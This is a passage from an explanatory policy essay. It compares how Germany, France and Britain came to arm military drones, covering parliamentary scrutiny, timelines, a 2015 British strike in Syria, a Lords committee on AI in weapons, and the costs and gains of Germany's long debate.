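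Britain moved faster than Germany. The Royal Air Force bought Reapers urgently for the war in Afghanistan, began flying them there in October 2007 and armed them in 2008. Parliament examined the drones in detail afterwards. The House of Commons defence committee reported on them in 2014 and asked for more openness.

In August 2015 a British Reaper drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Parliament had approved strikes only in Iraq, and the government justified the attack as self-defence. The following year, Parliament's human rights committee asked the government to clarify when it thought it could lawfully kill people outside an armed conflict.

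| | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first flying or leasing the drone to approving weapons | Almost 4 years, and almost 10 from the minister's first call | About 3½ years | Less than 1 year |
| Who decided | The budget committee, on a government proposal | The government | The government |
| Rules that resulted | 15 principles, then a committee resolution with conditions | Existing rules on force | Existing rules on force, later set out in doctrine |
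| What the public could read | The ministry's case and principles, expert statements, answers to questions | A Senate report and the minister's announcement | Military doctrine, committee reports with evidence, figures on flights and strikes |
| When parliament looked closely | Before the purchase | Shortly before the decision | Six years after the first armed flights |

Germany did best at giving public reasons before the decision, and Britain did best after it. British committees can choose a subject, question ministers in public and publish the evidence, even when no purchase is pending. German committees have more power over contracts, but the defence committee usually meets in private.

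The House of Lords also examined AI in weapons. A special committee took evidence in public during 2023 and reported that December, after less than a year. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to give parliament enough information to scrutinise them early. The government declined to adopt a definition. British parliamentarians could make a good argument quickly, but they had no way to make a contract conditional on their recommendations.

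None of the three countries gave people in the areas of deployment a regular place in the process. France skipped the debate but still waited 27 months after the announcement before its drones first carried weapons on operations, in December 2019. Germany's drones were still unarmed 27 months after its vote.

### What Germany lost and gained

Berlin Policy Journal concluded that the fixation on American strikes had harmed the Bundeswehr, which for years went without equipment it wanted and arguably needed. Carnegie Endowment (2021) linked the lack of armed drones to the danger in Afghanistan, where 54 German soldiers had been killed since 2003, and cited a 2007 suicide bombing in Kunduz that killed three of them. But a drone crew can see little sign of a suicide bomber in a city before the explosion, so that attack is a weak example of what missiles could have prevented.

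The losses differ by period. If the ministry had bought armed drones in 2016, as its 2013 plans allowed, the drones could have protected troops in Afghanistan and Mali for several years.

The SPD's refusal in December 2020 probably did not prevent any deployment. According to the Left Party's summary of the government's plans that autumn, the Heron TP was to go to Afghanistan from 2021 and to Mali from 2024. The Bundeswehr left Afghanistan before missiles could have been ready, and it left Mali before the drone was due there.

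The loss of training was more certain. The government said in October 2020 that the air force would design weapons courses only after the Bundestag had approved arming the drones. Until then, the air force taught crews to operate cameras and sensors. By the time of the German vote, British crews had been using armed drones for about 14 years.

The long debate gave Germany rules, including a ban on extrajudicial killing, before its drone crews had fired a shot. Britain was arguing about targeted killing after it had happened. Germany could also learn from other countries. Franke (2021) counted more than 20 states with armed drones, compared with three that were using them in the early 2000s. She thought it important to argue about the rules, but added that Germans also had to trust the political majority, the instruments of control and the Bundeswehr. Franke and Scheidt had earlier named trust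 and parliamentary control among the subjects that the debate had perhaps not covered enough.

It is harder to argue that the long wait made the decision more legitimate. Public support grew mostly while the formal debate was dormant, and a majority in the Forsa poll already accepted armed drones under conditions in 2013. The rules did not need ten years either, since in 2020 the SPD specialists' conditions and the ministry's principles were both ready less than eight weeks after the ministry's opening panel.
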